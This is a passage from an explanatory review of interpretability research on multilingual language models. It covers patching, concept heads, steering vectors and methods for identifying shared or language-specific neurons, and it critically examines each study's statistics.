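The middle result shows that by layer 12, the state at the quotation mark already contains the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the word to translate. The French word for "lemon" is still present earlier in the target prompt, so attention in the following layers retrieves its meaning, and the model expresses it in Italian. By layer 16, the state also contains the source prompt's word, so a patch at that layer or later replaces the target word as well.

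Before layer 12, the state seems to mainly mark where an answer belongs. Dumas and colleagues replaced the source prompt with one in the same format that mixed words and languages at random, so that it defined no task. The model still translated correctly when they patched in the state from this random prompt at layers 0 to 11. Replacing the quotation marks in the random prompt with "@" made translation worse in the earliest layers but had little effect from layers 5 to 11. By layer 5, the marker apparently no longer depended on the symbol used for it.

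The stage with the right word in the wrong language was less pronounced in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which suggests that these models determine the language and the concept in overlapping layers. The order may also depend on the task, since Fierro and colleagues found the reverse when models recalled facts.

### Averaging one concept over several languages

Two explanations fit these results. In the first, the model represents concept and language separately, and its last layers express the concept in whichever output language the prompt requires. In the second, the two are entangled, so the model works out "book in German" and then applies a procedure specific to converting German to Italian. With ten languages, the first explanation requires ten procedures, one for each output language, while the second requires ninety, one for each ordered pair of languages.

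Patching at the quotation mark had never produced the source concept in the target language, in this case 书, "book" in Chinese. To get this answer, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch to the last token of the word being translated, where they expected the model to gather the word's meaning. They replaced the state at a chosen layer and every later one, because the final position picks up the concept over several layers. The model then answered 书 with high probability if the replacement began at any layer from 0 to 15. Both explanations predict this, since a model with a separate procedure for every language pair could detect the German word and switch to its German-to-Chinese procedure.

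In the deciding test, Dumas and colleagues took the states for one concept from five prompts. The input words were in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and each prompt had a different output language. They averaged the states at each layer and inserted the result into the French-to-Chinese prompt.

A toy example with three of the input languages shows why the two explanations predict different results. Suppose the first number in a state represents the concept of a book and the other three represent German, Spanish and Russian. The states and their average are then

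- "Buch": (4, 3, 0, 0)
- "libro": (4, 0, 3, 0)
- "книга": (4, 0, 0, 3)
- average: (4, 1, 1, 1).

The concept part is unchanged, while the length of the language part falls from 3 to √3, or about 1.7. In general, averaging k language parts of equal length at right angles to one another divides their length by √k, so five languages leave about 45 per cent. Averaging removes less if the language parts have something in common. For example, if every state had a fifth number, set to 2 for any language other than English, the average would still contain that 2. Averaging therefore shortens the language part but may not remove it, and the test works only if what is left does not disrupt later layers.

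If the representations were instead entangled, the same numbers would mean different things in different languages. "Book" might be (3, 0) in German, (0, 3) in Spanish and (−3, 0) in Russian, while "lemon" might be (0, 3), (−3, 0) and (3, 0) in the same languages. Averaged over the three languages, both words give (0, 1), so no later layer could distinguish them from the average.

Averaging across languages made the correct Chinese word more probable than using a single source prompt did. Dumas and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, in which the other languages can correct the error when a word in one language is ambiguous. German "Schloss", for example, means both "castle" and "lock". Averaging over five different German-to-Italian prompts did not help, so the gain came from the variety of languages rather than from averaging itself. The improvement also appeared in Llama 2 70B,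 Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

One of the five input words was Chinese, the language of the answer, so the average included the state of a word the model only had to copy. Copying could account for part of the gain, and the comparison with German-to-Italian prompts does not rule this out.

Averaging could also work under some forms of the second explanation. Suppose each of the five languages had its own direction reserved for words for books, and each language's word, such as the German "Buch", produced a 4 in that direction. The average would contain 0.8 in each of the five directions. Five separate procedures leading to Chinese could then each supply a fifth of the usual push towards 书, giving the same total. The test is therefore stronger evidence against representations that interfere with one another than against separate subspaces. Wu and colleagues' cosine measurements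 showed that translations were more alike than unrelated sentences, which would not be true if the reserved directions were at right angles.

### Writing a definition from an averaged state

Choosing one translated word is a narrow task, so Dumas and colleagues also had the models write definitions. The target prompt listed words with short definitions, all in one language, and ended with a word that had no definition. The researchers replaced that word's hidden state with an averaged state for another concept and let the model continue. In the English and French versions, none of the source words was in the language of the definition, which avoids the problem with the Chinese word.

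A separate model measured how similar each definition was in meaning to BabelNet's definition. Definitions written from patched states scored as well as those the model wrote when it saw the word itself, or better. States averaged over several languages did slightly better than states from a single language. States from translation prompts and definition prompts worked about equally well, so the representation of a concept doesn't seem to be specific to one task. The experiment worked in Llama 2, Aya and Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google.

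These experiments drew their concepts from a list of 200 picturable words in Basic English, a simplified vocabulary for learners. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that more complex concepts might behave differently. They did not test words specific to one language, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. They also leave open whether concepts and languages are entangled in subtler ways, which an average could easily hide. For example, a translated concept might keep its core meaning but lose associations found in only one language, and counting correct translations would not detect this.

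### Attention heads that copy meanings

A whole hidden state contains much more than a concept and a language. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, each of which moves its own information from one position to another. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that carry word meanings.

Earlier research had identified induction heads, which copy repeated text token by token. When a token occurs again, such a head makes the token that followed it last time more probable. Copying token by token can't explain how a model translates, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. Feucht and colleagues therefore searched for heads that copy a whole word at once. Their prompts contained a string of random tokens, then a word such as "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", and then the same random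 string again. They copied the output of one head at a time into a second run, in which the first half of the prompt had been replaced so that the prompt no longer contained "waxwing".

Feucht and colleagues measured how much each head raised the probability of "ax", the second token of the word, before "w" had appeared. A head that does this is probably carrying the whole word. It could instead be carrying an arbitrary string of tokens, but the largest effect on random strings was at most a third of that on real names and terms. The heads that passed this test, which the paper calls concept induction heads, were mostly in the early-middle layers and tended to attend to the last token of a word.

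To test what the heads are needed for, Feucht and colleagues ablated selected heads by fixing their outputs at their average values, and gave the models lists of ten words to translate, copy or replace with synonyms or antonyms. Without the concept heads, Llama 2 became worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. When the ordinary induction heads were ablated instead, it could still translate but failed to copy nonsense. It also paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy word for word, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia; one patient with the condition read "canary" as "parrot". Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B behaved much like Llama 2, but ablating ordinary induction heads in Pythia 6.9B gave less clear results. The division was also weaker for single-token words, where ordinary induction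 heads may help with meaning too.

Feucht and colleagues then took prompts like those of Dumas and colleagues and copied only the outputs of the concept heads at the final position. The source prompt translated from Spanish to Italian and the target prompt from Japanese to Chinese. When the source word meant "child", the model output the Chinese word for "child". Patching the whole state at this position had never combined the source concept with the target language in this way. The effect was strongest with the top 80 heads, about 8 per cent of all heads, and it also appeared in Llama 3 8B. Neither prompt contained English, so the result also passes the test of leaving English out of the language pair.

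Another set of heads, called function vector heads, carries information about the task, such as "give the antonym" or "translate into English". Copying their outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one made Llama 2 translate the German word into English instead of Russian. Choosing which heads to patch therefore lets one change either the meaning or the language while keeping the other. The two sets overlap, since the highest-scoring concept head in each Llama model was also the highest-scoring function vector head. The patches also don't show that the representations of meaning are neutral between languages, and Feucht and colleagues expect them to lean towards English.

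### A single direction for a rule of grammar

If languages share more than word meanings, a grammatical distinction such as singular and plural might also have one representation for all of them. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested this by changing only one direction of the hidden state. They compared pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are". Let b be the hidden state for the first sentence, s the state for the second and a a direction of length 1. The intervention replaces b with

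b + (s · a − b · a) a.

This gives b the same value along a as s has, and leaves the part of b at right angles to a unchanged. If b is (−2, 5), s is (3, 1) and a is (1, 0), the result is (3, 5). Boguraev and colleagues trained a until the swap made the model prefer "are" to "is". They then applied the direction learned in one language to sentences in another.

The study covered 15 languages, but not every construction exists in all of them. Chinese, for example, has no grammatical number. Besides number agreement, the study tested whether the model matches "he" or "she" to an earlier name, and whether it predicts an object after "I know that she saw" but not after "I know what she saw". The models were mGPT and Tiny Aya, both built to be multilingual, and two small Llama 3.2 models.

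In every model, directions learned in one language worked in others. The effect was larger than in two controls, one in which the possible next words were unrelated to the grammar and one that applied the direction to a different construction. The sentences had matching vocabulary across languages, so a trained direction could still have been only linking translated words. Boguraev and colleagues therefore tested the directions on other grammatical continuations not used in training, and they generally still worked. The pronouns could not be tested this way because there were no suitable alternatives across the languages.

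Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax at all nine sentence positions examined. Transfer between languages with entirely different scripts also exceeded the controls, so shared tokens can't fully explain the effect.

For mGPT, whose training data are public, the researchers asked which languages passed on the most transfer and which received the most. The same languages tended to do both, although the researchers had expected languages with much training text to pass it on and those with little to receive it. They call these languages hubs, meaning well-connected points in a network rather than a stage of processing. A language's hub score is the average of the transfer it passes on and the transfer it receives. Its typological centrality measures how similar its syntax is to that of the other languages in the sample.

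| Correlation in mGPT | Number agreement | Pronoun gender | Object questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer passed on and transfer received | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Hub score and typological centrality | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Hub score and amount of training text | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

Boguraev and colleagues conclude that hub scores follow centrality rather than the amount of training text. The results for pronoun gender support this less well than the others. For that construction, the amount of training text correlated at 0.63 with transfer passed on and at 0.77 with transfer received, almost as strongly as centrality did.

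The correlations are based on only seven to 13 languages, and Boguraev and colleagues call them suggestive. To be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 with seven languages or about 0.55 with 13. Only the correlations for centrality (0.85) and for transfer in both directions (0.89) are clearly above both thresholds. Centrality also depends on the sample, because 11 of the 15 languages come from Europe, which makes a typical European language central by construction. A sample with more African or South Asian languages could have a different centre.

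The evidence for shared grammar is better than the evidence for these hubs, since it comes from four models and includes controls. But it concerns one property at a time, and we can't infer the rest of the mechanism from a direction that controls singular and plural. For example, Arabic has a separate form for two of something, and the method would not show how a model represents it.

### Steering sentiment with English words

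The experiments so far replaced part of a state with the corresponding part from another run. Wu and colleagues instead tested whether a vector made from English words can steer text in another language. They used a method from *Activation Addition* (2023), which resembles the topic steering of Schut and colleagues but takes its direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. They ran Llama 3 on "Good" and on "Bad", subtracted one state from the other at layer 17, multiplied the difference by 5, and added it at the same layer near the beginning of a new text. For comparison, they made vectors from the Spanish words "Bueno" and "Malo" and the Chinese words 好 and 坏.

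The experiment used the difference between hidden states rather than between the words' token vectors because token vectors often line up across languages. The difference between "Good" and "Bad" may resemble the difference between "Bueno" and "Malo" before any layer has processed them. Shifting hidden states by the difference between token vectors could therefore work even if the model had no shared middle stage.

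The models continued 1,000 Spanish texts and 1,000 Chinese product reviews. A separate classifier then scored the sentiment of the continuations, with higher scores for more positive text. The figures are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations between 0.022 and 0.040.

| Text and steering words | Unsteered | Pushed towards negative | Pushed towards positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish text, Spanish words | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
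| Spanish text, English words | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.159 |
| Chinese text, Chinese words | 0.178 | 0.152 | 0.153 |
| Chinese text, English words | 0.178 | 0.161 | 0.179 |

Wu and colleagues describe steering across languages as consistently successful, and sometimes better than steering in the language of the text. The English words moved all four averages in the intended direction, whereas the Chinese words meant to make Chinese text more positive made it more negative. But the effects of the English words are small. If the ten runs are independent, each of the four changes is less than twice its standard error, and the change from 0.178 to 0.179 is negligible.

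The result is clearer for Llama 2. The English words lowered the score of Spanish text from 0.144 to 0.097, about five standard errors, while the Spanish words barely changed it (0.143). The continuations generally stayed fluent and on topic. One exception was Chinese text that Wu and colleagues steered towards positive sentiment with Chinese words. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, averaged 546 instead of 15 and varied enormously between runs.

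Steering with English words can therefore work, but these results don't show that it works as well as steering in the language of the text. The experiments didn't include a random vector of the same length for comparison, so the smaller changes could come from disturbing the model in any direction.

### When a push works without revealing the mechanism

An intervention can change the output by a route that the model doesn't normally take, so an effect from adding a direction doesn't show that the model relies on it. A vector made from sentences about Paris probably partly encodes the word "Paris" itself, and adding enough of it will make the word more probable even if the model never uses that direction to represent the city.

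Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, examined how much such results depend on the measurement method. They audited 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Larger Qwen3 models appeared easier to steer towards a concept under a common procedure that added a vector of arbitrary length at a fixed layer and measured only the probability of the target word's first token.

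The length matters because hidden states differ in size from model to model. A vector of length 5 changes a state of length 20 by a quarter but a state of length 50 by only a tenth. In the Qwen3 models, the raw vector amounted to between 12 and 27 per cent of the state's length, with no regular relation to model size. Wu, Zhao and Chen therefore set the strength as a fraction c of the state's own length,

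h′ = h + c |h| d/|d|,

where d is the steering vector. They also required each vector to pass three checks. A Paris vector had to raise the probability of words about Paris relative to words about Tokyo, a Tokyo vector had to do the reverse, and random vectors had to do neither. Finally, they chose the layer and strength using some concepts and measured the effect on others.

Steering towards 24 concepts worked in every Qwen3 model from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with 71 to 100 per cent of the concepts passing. When the layer and strength were fixed by hand, pass rates had ranged from 25 to 88 per cent. The apparent growth with model size was no longer significant after correcting any one of the units, the measure, or the choice of layer and strength, although a moderate increase remains possible. Stronger steering helped only up to a point, after which it damaged the text.

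In the sentiment experiment, Wu and colleagues multiplied every vector by 5 without first making the vectors equally long, so the English and Spanish vectors may have changed the hidden states by different amounts. They also intervened at layer 17 of 32, while the Qwen3 models in the audit responded best at about 80 per cent of their depth. The small effects in Llama 3 may therefore understate how well English vectors work, and any difference between two languages may reflect the length of the vectors.

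The audit doesn't fully answer the objection about mechanism. Its Paris vectors came from Chinese and English sentences, some naming the city and others only describing it, as in "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands". Wu, Zhao and Chen suggest a stricter test, building vectors only from sentences that don't name the city, since those vectors couldn't work by adding the word itself to the hidden state. They also didn't test whether a vector made in one language works in another.

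Patching is less open to the objection than steering, because the model produced the copied state in normal operation. This isn't true of the averaged states that Dumas and colleagues used, since the model never produces an average over five languages. Their evidence is that the later layers handled the average well, both in choosing a word and in writing a definition. Ablation comes closest to showing that the model relies on a component. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the concept heads, the model got worse at translating but not at copying nonsense, as expected if it normally translates through those heads.

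Even ablation results depend on how researchers choose what to remove. Wu, Zhao and Chen ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's predictions in Chinese or English and disabled the top ones. Disabling the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but disabling the English neurons clearly harmed English more in only five. This contrast is weak evidence that Chinese has its own neurons and English mostly does not, because it disappeared when they ranked neurons by how strongly they responded to each language. With that ranking, each language was harmed more by the loss of its own neurons in seven of nine models. A neuron can respond strongly to a language without being needed for it. Similarly, forcing on one of the neurons most selective for a single concept degraded the text without bringing up the concept, whereas a direction spread over many neurons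 did bring it up.

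## Finding single neurons that serve many languages

A model with seven billion parameters can have almost half a million neurons, so researchers rank them with a formula, and the choice of formula partly determines what kind of neuron they find. In the audit by Wu, Zhao and Chen, English appeared to have its own neurons under one ranking but few under another. The same problem affects the search for neurons that many languages share.

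### Activation thresholds and entropy

The simplest rule treats a neuron as active when its activation is above zero. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) uses this rule in a baseline that assigns a neuron to a language if it is active on every sentence in that language's sample. The resulting sets are large and overlap, so some neurons belong to several languages. *Sharing Matters* (2024) compared translations of the same input in ten languages and called a neuron all-shared if it was active for every translation. Disabling the all-shared neurons reduced performance by up to 91.6 per cent. Similar languages did not always share more neurons.

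A neuron can be active for every translation of a sentence without responding to its meaning. If a neuron is active at random on 90 per cent of inputs, it will be active for all ten translations of a sentence about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). If it is active at random on half of inputs, this will happen for about one sentence in a thousand. Selecting neurons that are active for every translation therefore favours those that are almost always active.

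Tang, Luo and colleagues introduced a measure of how evenly a neuron's activity is spread over languages in *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024). Let p_k be the share of tokens in language k on which the neuron's activation is above zero. Dividing each p_k by the sum over all languages gives q_k, and the entropy is

H = −Σ_k q_k log q_k.

With four languages, a neuron active only in French has an entropy of 0. A neuron equally active in Spanish and Portuguese but inactive in the other two has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69, and one equally active in all four has an entropy of log 4, or 1.39. Tang and colleagues selected the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy, then assigned each to the languages in which its activation probability exceeded a threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) gives this threshold as the 95th percentile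 of all activation probabilities. A neuron active in both Spanish and Portuguese can therefore still count as language-specific.

The entropy measure is still in use, and *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applied it to both neurons and features. But high entropy does not identify a hub, because dividing by the sum removes the overall level of activity. A neuron that is active on 1 per cent of tokens in every language, perhaps those about animals, has the same entropy as one that is active on 99 per cent. Low entropy can also mislead, because a neuron for food will look partly French if the French sample contains more recipes than the others.

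### Average precision

Suau and colleagues started from concepts instead of languages in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020). As Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, explain, the method treats a neuron's activation as a prediction that a sentence contains the concept. The researcher ranks all sentences from the highest activation to the lowest and computes the average precision,

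AP = (1/R) Σ_r r/k_r,

where R is the number of sentences with the concept and k_r is the rank of the r-th of them. Suppose four of ten sentences are about cats, and the neuron ranks them 1st, 2nd, 4th and 7th. Then

AP = (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/7)/4 = 0.83.

A perfect detector would put the cat sentences in the first four places and score 1. A random order of the ten sentences would score 0.53 on average. In a large sample, the score for a random order would be close to 0.40, the share of cat sentences.

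Ten sentences are enough to illustrate the method but too few to search a model for cat neurons. There are 210 ways to place four cat sentences among ten ranks, and only one gives a perfect score. If 100,000 neurons had random activations, about 476 would get a perfect score by chance.

In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, the best units scored close to 1 for many concepts, including 0.9999 for "truck" and 0.9987 for "spring" in the sense of the season. A high score alone does not show that a neuron detects a concept rather than a word, because a neuron that detects the string "truck" will score just as well if every sentence about trucks contains it. Searching in several languages can tell the two apart, since no single string matches "truck", "Lastwagen" and 卡车. Riemenschneider and Frank searched a model during training for neurons that respond to one concept in several languages.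 As Sajjad and colleagues point out, scoring each neuron separately can miss a concept that a group of neurons represents jointly.

### Chance overlap

Suppose a researcher lists the 500 best cat detectors among 100,000 neurons, once with English sentences and once with French ones. If the two lists were unrelated, each neuron on the French list would have a probability of 500/100,000 of being on the English list too, so the expected overlap is

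500 × 500/100,000 = 2.5 neurons.

An overlap of ten or more would occur by chance less than once in 3,000 comparisons. Three unrelated lists would have 0.0125 neurons in common on average.

These figures assume that every neuron is equally likely to make a list, which is rarely true. If only 5,000 neurons are ever active enough to reach the top 500, the expected overlap rises to 500 × 500/5,000 = 50. An observed overlap of 50 would then be twenty times the simple estimate but no evidence that the two languages share neurons specific to "cat". A better baseline is the overlap between the English list for "cat" and the French list for "train", because highly active neurons inflate this overlap too. Comparing translations with unrelated sentences serves the same purpose when measuring cosine similarity.

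### Relevance to the output

*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) ranked neurons by their contribution to the model's output rather than by their activity. It used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with a score at the output and divides it among the previous layer's neurons in proportion to their contributions. If two neurons contribute 6 and 4 to a score of 10, they receive relevance 6 and 4. The method then repeats this division layer by layer, keeping the total the same.

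This gives each neuron one relevance value per text. Le and Li measured how concentrated these values are in each language with their kurtosis,

K = E[(R − μ)⁴]/σ⁴,

where R is the relevance, μ its mean and σ its standard deviation. They selected neurons with high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the others. A neuron with relevance 1 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98, while one with relevance 1 on half the texts has a kurtosis of 1. The measure thus favours neurons that matter for a few texts. It also ignores the size of the contribution, since multiplying every relevance value by 1,000 leaves the kurtosis unchanged.

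Le and Li then set the selected neurons in Llama 2 7B to zero and tested the model on multiple-choice questions in three languages. As a control, they disabled the same number of random neurons in the same kinds of component. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Disabled neurons | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for English | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
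| Selected for Chinese | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Selected for Vietnamese | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 |
| Random, as many as for English | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Random, as many as for Chinese | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Random, as many as for Vietnamese | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Le and Li conclude that the neurons are selective for a language without being exclusive to it. This is a fair description of the Vietnamese set, but disabling the Chinese set harmed performance in Chinese less than in the other languages, and only half as much as disabling random neurons did. Disabling the English set harmed performance in Vietnamese almost as much as in English. Each question in the three tests has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. The intact model scored 46 per cent in English and 37 per cent in Vietnamese, so disabling the English set removed about half of its advantage over guessing in English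 and three quarters in Vietnamese. This is poor evidence for English neurons, but it suggests that many of these neurons serve several languages.

Neurons that Le and Li selected by entropy had almost no effect, changing accuracy by at most 1.2 points in any language. Other studies have used different models and tests, so this result doesn't prove that the entropy method always selects unimportant neurons.

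### Shared neurons over model generations

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, looked for shared neurons in 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They use "neuron" broadly, for a row or column of any parameter matrix, including those in attention. A neuron N counts as activated by a text x if removing it changes the model's output by at least a threshold σ:

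‖LLM(x) − LLM_without N(x)‖ ≥ σ.

A neuron is related to a language if this holds for every text in the language's sample of 1,000 web sentences. Removing neurons one at a time would take too long, so Chen and colleagues measured the change in the output of the neuron's own layer. For a feed-forward neuron, this change equals the size of its activation over the text times the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream.

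A neuron is called "shared" if it is related to all six languages in the study (English, Chinese, French, German, Thai and Swahili). Any other neuron related to a language is called "exclusive" to it, which is misleading because a neuron related to every language except Swahili counts as exclusive to each of the other five. Shared neurons made up roughly 0.3 per cent of all neurons, as did each language's exclusive neurons.

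Within a model series, the ratio of shared to exclusive neurons rose from one generation to the next, as did scores on multilingual tests of knowledge and mathematics. The correlation between the two averaged 0.92. However, the groups of similarly sized Qwen models contain only two or three models each, and two points always lie on a straight line, so this average is weaker evidence than it looks. The relationship also held across families, though more loosely, and the Gemma models had both the highest ratios and the best scores.

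Chen and colleagues then compared what the two kinds of neuron do. They disabled each group, measured the rise in perplexity, and divided it by the number of neurons in the group. The importance of shared neurons for a language is

(ΔPPL_shared/number of shared neurons) / (ΔPPL_exclusive/number of exclusive neurons).

If disabling 1,000 shared neurons raises perplexity by 30 and disabling 1,000 exclusive neurons raises it by 10, the importance of the shared neurons is 3. In older models such as Llama 1 7B and the Qwen1.5 series, the two groups mattered about equally. In recent models such as the Qwen2.5 series, disabling the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than disabling the exclusive ones. Disabling the same number of random neurons hardly changed perplexity. Chen and colleagues infer that shared neurons in recent models have become "language-agnostic"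 and support abstract thought.

The method used to select the neurons could by itself produce much of this difference. If the threshold is 1, a neuron with an effect of 10 in every language counts as shared. A neuron with an effect of 1.05 in French and 0.95 elsewhere counts as exclusive to French, even though its effect is nearly the same in every language. Strong neurons tend to pass the threshold everywhere, while weak ones pass in some languages and narrowly fail in others. Shared neurons would then matter more even if none of them had anything to do with meaning. If newer models concentrate more of their activity in a few very strong neurons, the gap would also grow with each model generation.

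The requirement that a neuron respond to every sentence is an even bigger obstacle to calling it a semantic hub. This would exclude a neuron that represents cats, because it wouldn't respond to sentences about other things. Unless the detection procedure relaxes this requirement, the shared neurons were active on all 6,000 sentences, regardless of subject. They may be indispensable, but they resemble the constant in the toy example of cats and dogs more than a concept.

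A training experiment provides some independent support for the distinction between the two groups. Chen and colleagues continued training three Llama models while updating only selected neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, updating exclusive neurons raised the average score on multilingual mathematics problems by 4.0 points, while updating shared neurons raised it by 0.3 and updating random ones lowered it by 0.6. In Llama 3.2 3B, updating shared neurons helped more, with a gain of 5.7 points against 3.6 for exclusive neurons. The suggested explanation is that the larger model's shared neurons were already well trained. In the smallest model, updating exclusive neurons again helped slightly more. These gains do not show what the shared neurons represent.

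### Activation patterns and language regions

In *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024) found evidence of sharing across languages by looking at all the neurons together. They ran 100 Bible verses in several languages through BLOOM, averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens of a verse, and joined the results from all layers into one vector. Translations of the same verse had more similar vectors than different verses in different languages, even for Chinese and Arabic, which share no tokens with the other languages. This difference in similarity was larger in the middle layers than in the first and last ones.

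This is good evidence for a shared arrangement of activity, with an appropriate baseline. As with hidden states, though, similar patterns don't imply that any one neuron stands for a meaning. The neurons that Zeng and colleagues did pick out individually were those for single languages. For each neuron, they calculated how much it contributes to the similarity between different verses in the same language, then compared the contribution S_l for language l with the contributions for all languages:

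z_l = (S_l − μ)/σ.

Neurons with a score above 2 for a language formed its "key linguistic region". With nine languages, a neuron that contributes equally to two of them and not at all to the rest scores 1.87 for each of the two, so it belongs to no region. A neuron that contributes 1 in Arabic and 0 elsewhere scores 2.83 for Arabic, but so does one that contributes 11 in Arabic and 10 elsewhere, because the score depends only on differences between languages. A region can therefore include neurons that contribute heavily to every language.

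The ablations suggest that this happened with Arabic. Disabling the French region raised perplexity by 20 per cent in French and by only 1 or 2 per cent in the other languages, as expected. Disabling the Arabic region raised perplexity by 309 per cent in Arabic but also by at least 47 per cent in every other language. The region's size can't explain the damage, because it contained 9.4 per cent of all neurons, and disabling a random 10 per cent raised perplexity by only 10 to 13 per cent. Zeng and colleagues say that perplexity in other languages stayed almost the same, which is true of most regions but not this one. They did not disable only the neurons that translations share, so the study does not test shared neurons directly.

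### Neurons that move states into the shared space

The neurons considered so far count as shared because of where they are active or what happens without them. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue instead looked for neurons that move a hidden state towards the region shared by all languages, or from there back towards one language. They represented the shared region by the average state C of parallel sentences in English and one other language, and each language's own region by the average for that language alone. A neuron's score is the average over many sentences of

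cos(h + a + αv, C) − cos(h + a, C),

where h is the state from the previous layer, a is what attention adds, α is the neuron's activation, and v is the vector that the neuron adds. Suppose C is (1, 1) and the state after attention is (3, 0). The cosine between them is 0.71. If the neuron adds (0, 1), the state becomes (3, 1) and the cosine rises to 0.89, so the neuron scores 0.19 on this sentence.

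Tezuka and Inoue searched layers 1 to 20 for neurons that move states towards the shared region, and layers 21 to 32 for neurons that move them towards a language's own region. In Llama 3 8B, most of the second group were in the final layer. The second group's activations also distinguished a sentence's language better than the first group's did, so these neurons account for at least some of the language-specific neurons in other studies.

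The lists of incoming neurons overlapped heavily. Dutch and Italian shared about 860 of their top 1,000 neurons, and Japanese and Dutch shared about 560. Chance would produce only three or four. Part of the overlap comes from the method, because English supplied half of every target, and neurons that move states towards English will score well in every list.

Disabling the top 1,000 incoming neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the total, sharply reduced how much more similar translations were than unrelated sentences. Disabling 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. This comes closer to testing meaning than the perplexity measurements do. But the average state C has no particular meaning, because averaging over many sentences cancels most of what distinguishes them. A neuron can move every state towards C by adding the same vector each time. The difference between two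 cosine similarities can also shrink when a vector common to the states grows, as the earlier example showed.

Tezuka and Inoue also tested the neurons on factual questions that the model had originally answered reasonably well. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

| Language | Intact model | Change without incoming neurons | Change without random neurons |
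|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |

The accuracy losses show that the neurons matter, but Dutch and Italian surprisingly lost far more than Japanese and Korean. Japanese and Korean start furthest from English, so they should depend most on neurons that move them towards the shared region. Dutch and Italian already lie close to that region, and the researchers think this is why their translations stayed partly aligned after the ablation. Dutch and Italian may have lost more accuracy because the neurons also perform general functions needed to answer in these languages.

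### A localizer for grammatical agreement

Brain researchers look for regions that respond to faces by comparing activity when people see faces with activity when they see other objects. This procedure is called a functional localizer. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, adapted it to find units that respond to grammar in seven language models. They examined coordinates of the hidden state rather than feed-forward neurons. For each coordinate, they took the absolute value at the last token of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and calculated

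t = (m₁ − m₂)/√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m, s and n are the mean, standard deviation and number of sentences in each condition. With 500 sentences per condition, means of 2.0 and 1.5 and standard deviations of 1 give a t of 7.9. A coordinate that is always at 10 has no difference between its means, so it can't make the list however active it is. This is the method's main advantage over activation thresholds.

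Kryvosheieva and colleagues studied 67 grammatical phenomena in English, using 1,000 pairs of sentences for each, and selected the top 1 per cent of units for each phenomenon. When they selected units separately from two halves of the sentences, the two lists shared 63 to 95 per cent of their units, depending on the phenomenon. Two random lists of this length would share 1 per cent. Lists from grammatical sentences with arbitrary labels shared 1.03 per cent, so unusually active or variable units do not explain the high overlaps.

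Disabling the selected units lowered accuracy at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop for the selected units ranged from 20.9 points in Gemma 3 4B to 0.8 in DeepSeek 7B. Different kinds of agreement, such as "the dogs bark" and "these dogs", shared 15 to 23 per cent of their units with each other, while agreement shared 6 to 8 per cent of its units with other phenomena.

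The units are less specific to grammar than these figures suggest. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs without breaking grammatical rules, the units that responded to the change overlapped with the agreement units by 13 per cent, close to the lower end of the range for overlap between kinds of agreement.

Agreement units in Gemma overlapped by 10 per cent between English and Russian, but by only 2.2 per cent between English and Chinese, little more than the 1 per cent expected by chance. In a comparison of subject–verb agreement across 90 languages, the overlap ranged from none for pairs such as Tamil and Breton to 72 per cent for Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Languages with more similar syntax shared more units, and Boguraev and colleagues likewise found more transfer between languages with more similar syntax. Most languages therefore have no common set of units for agreement,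 but related languages reuse many of the same ones. Only the English units were disabled, so the shared units' effect on agreement in other languages remains untested.

### Are the shared neurons semantic hubs?

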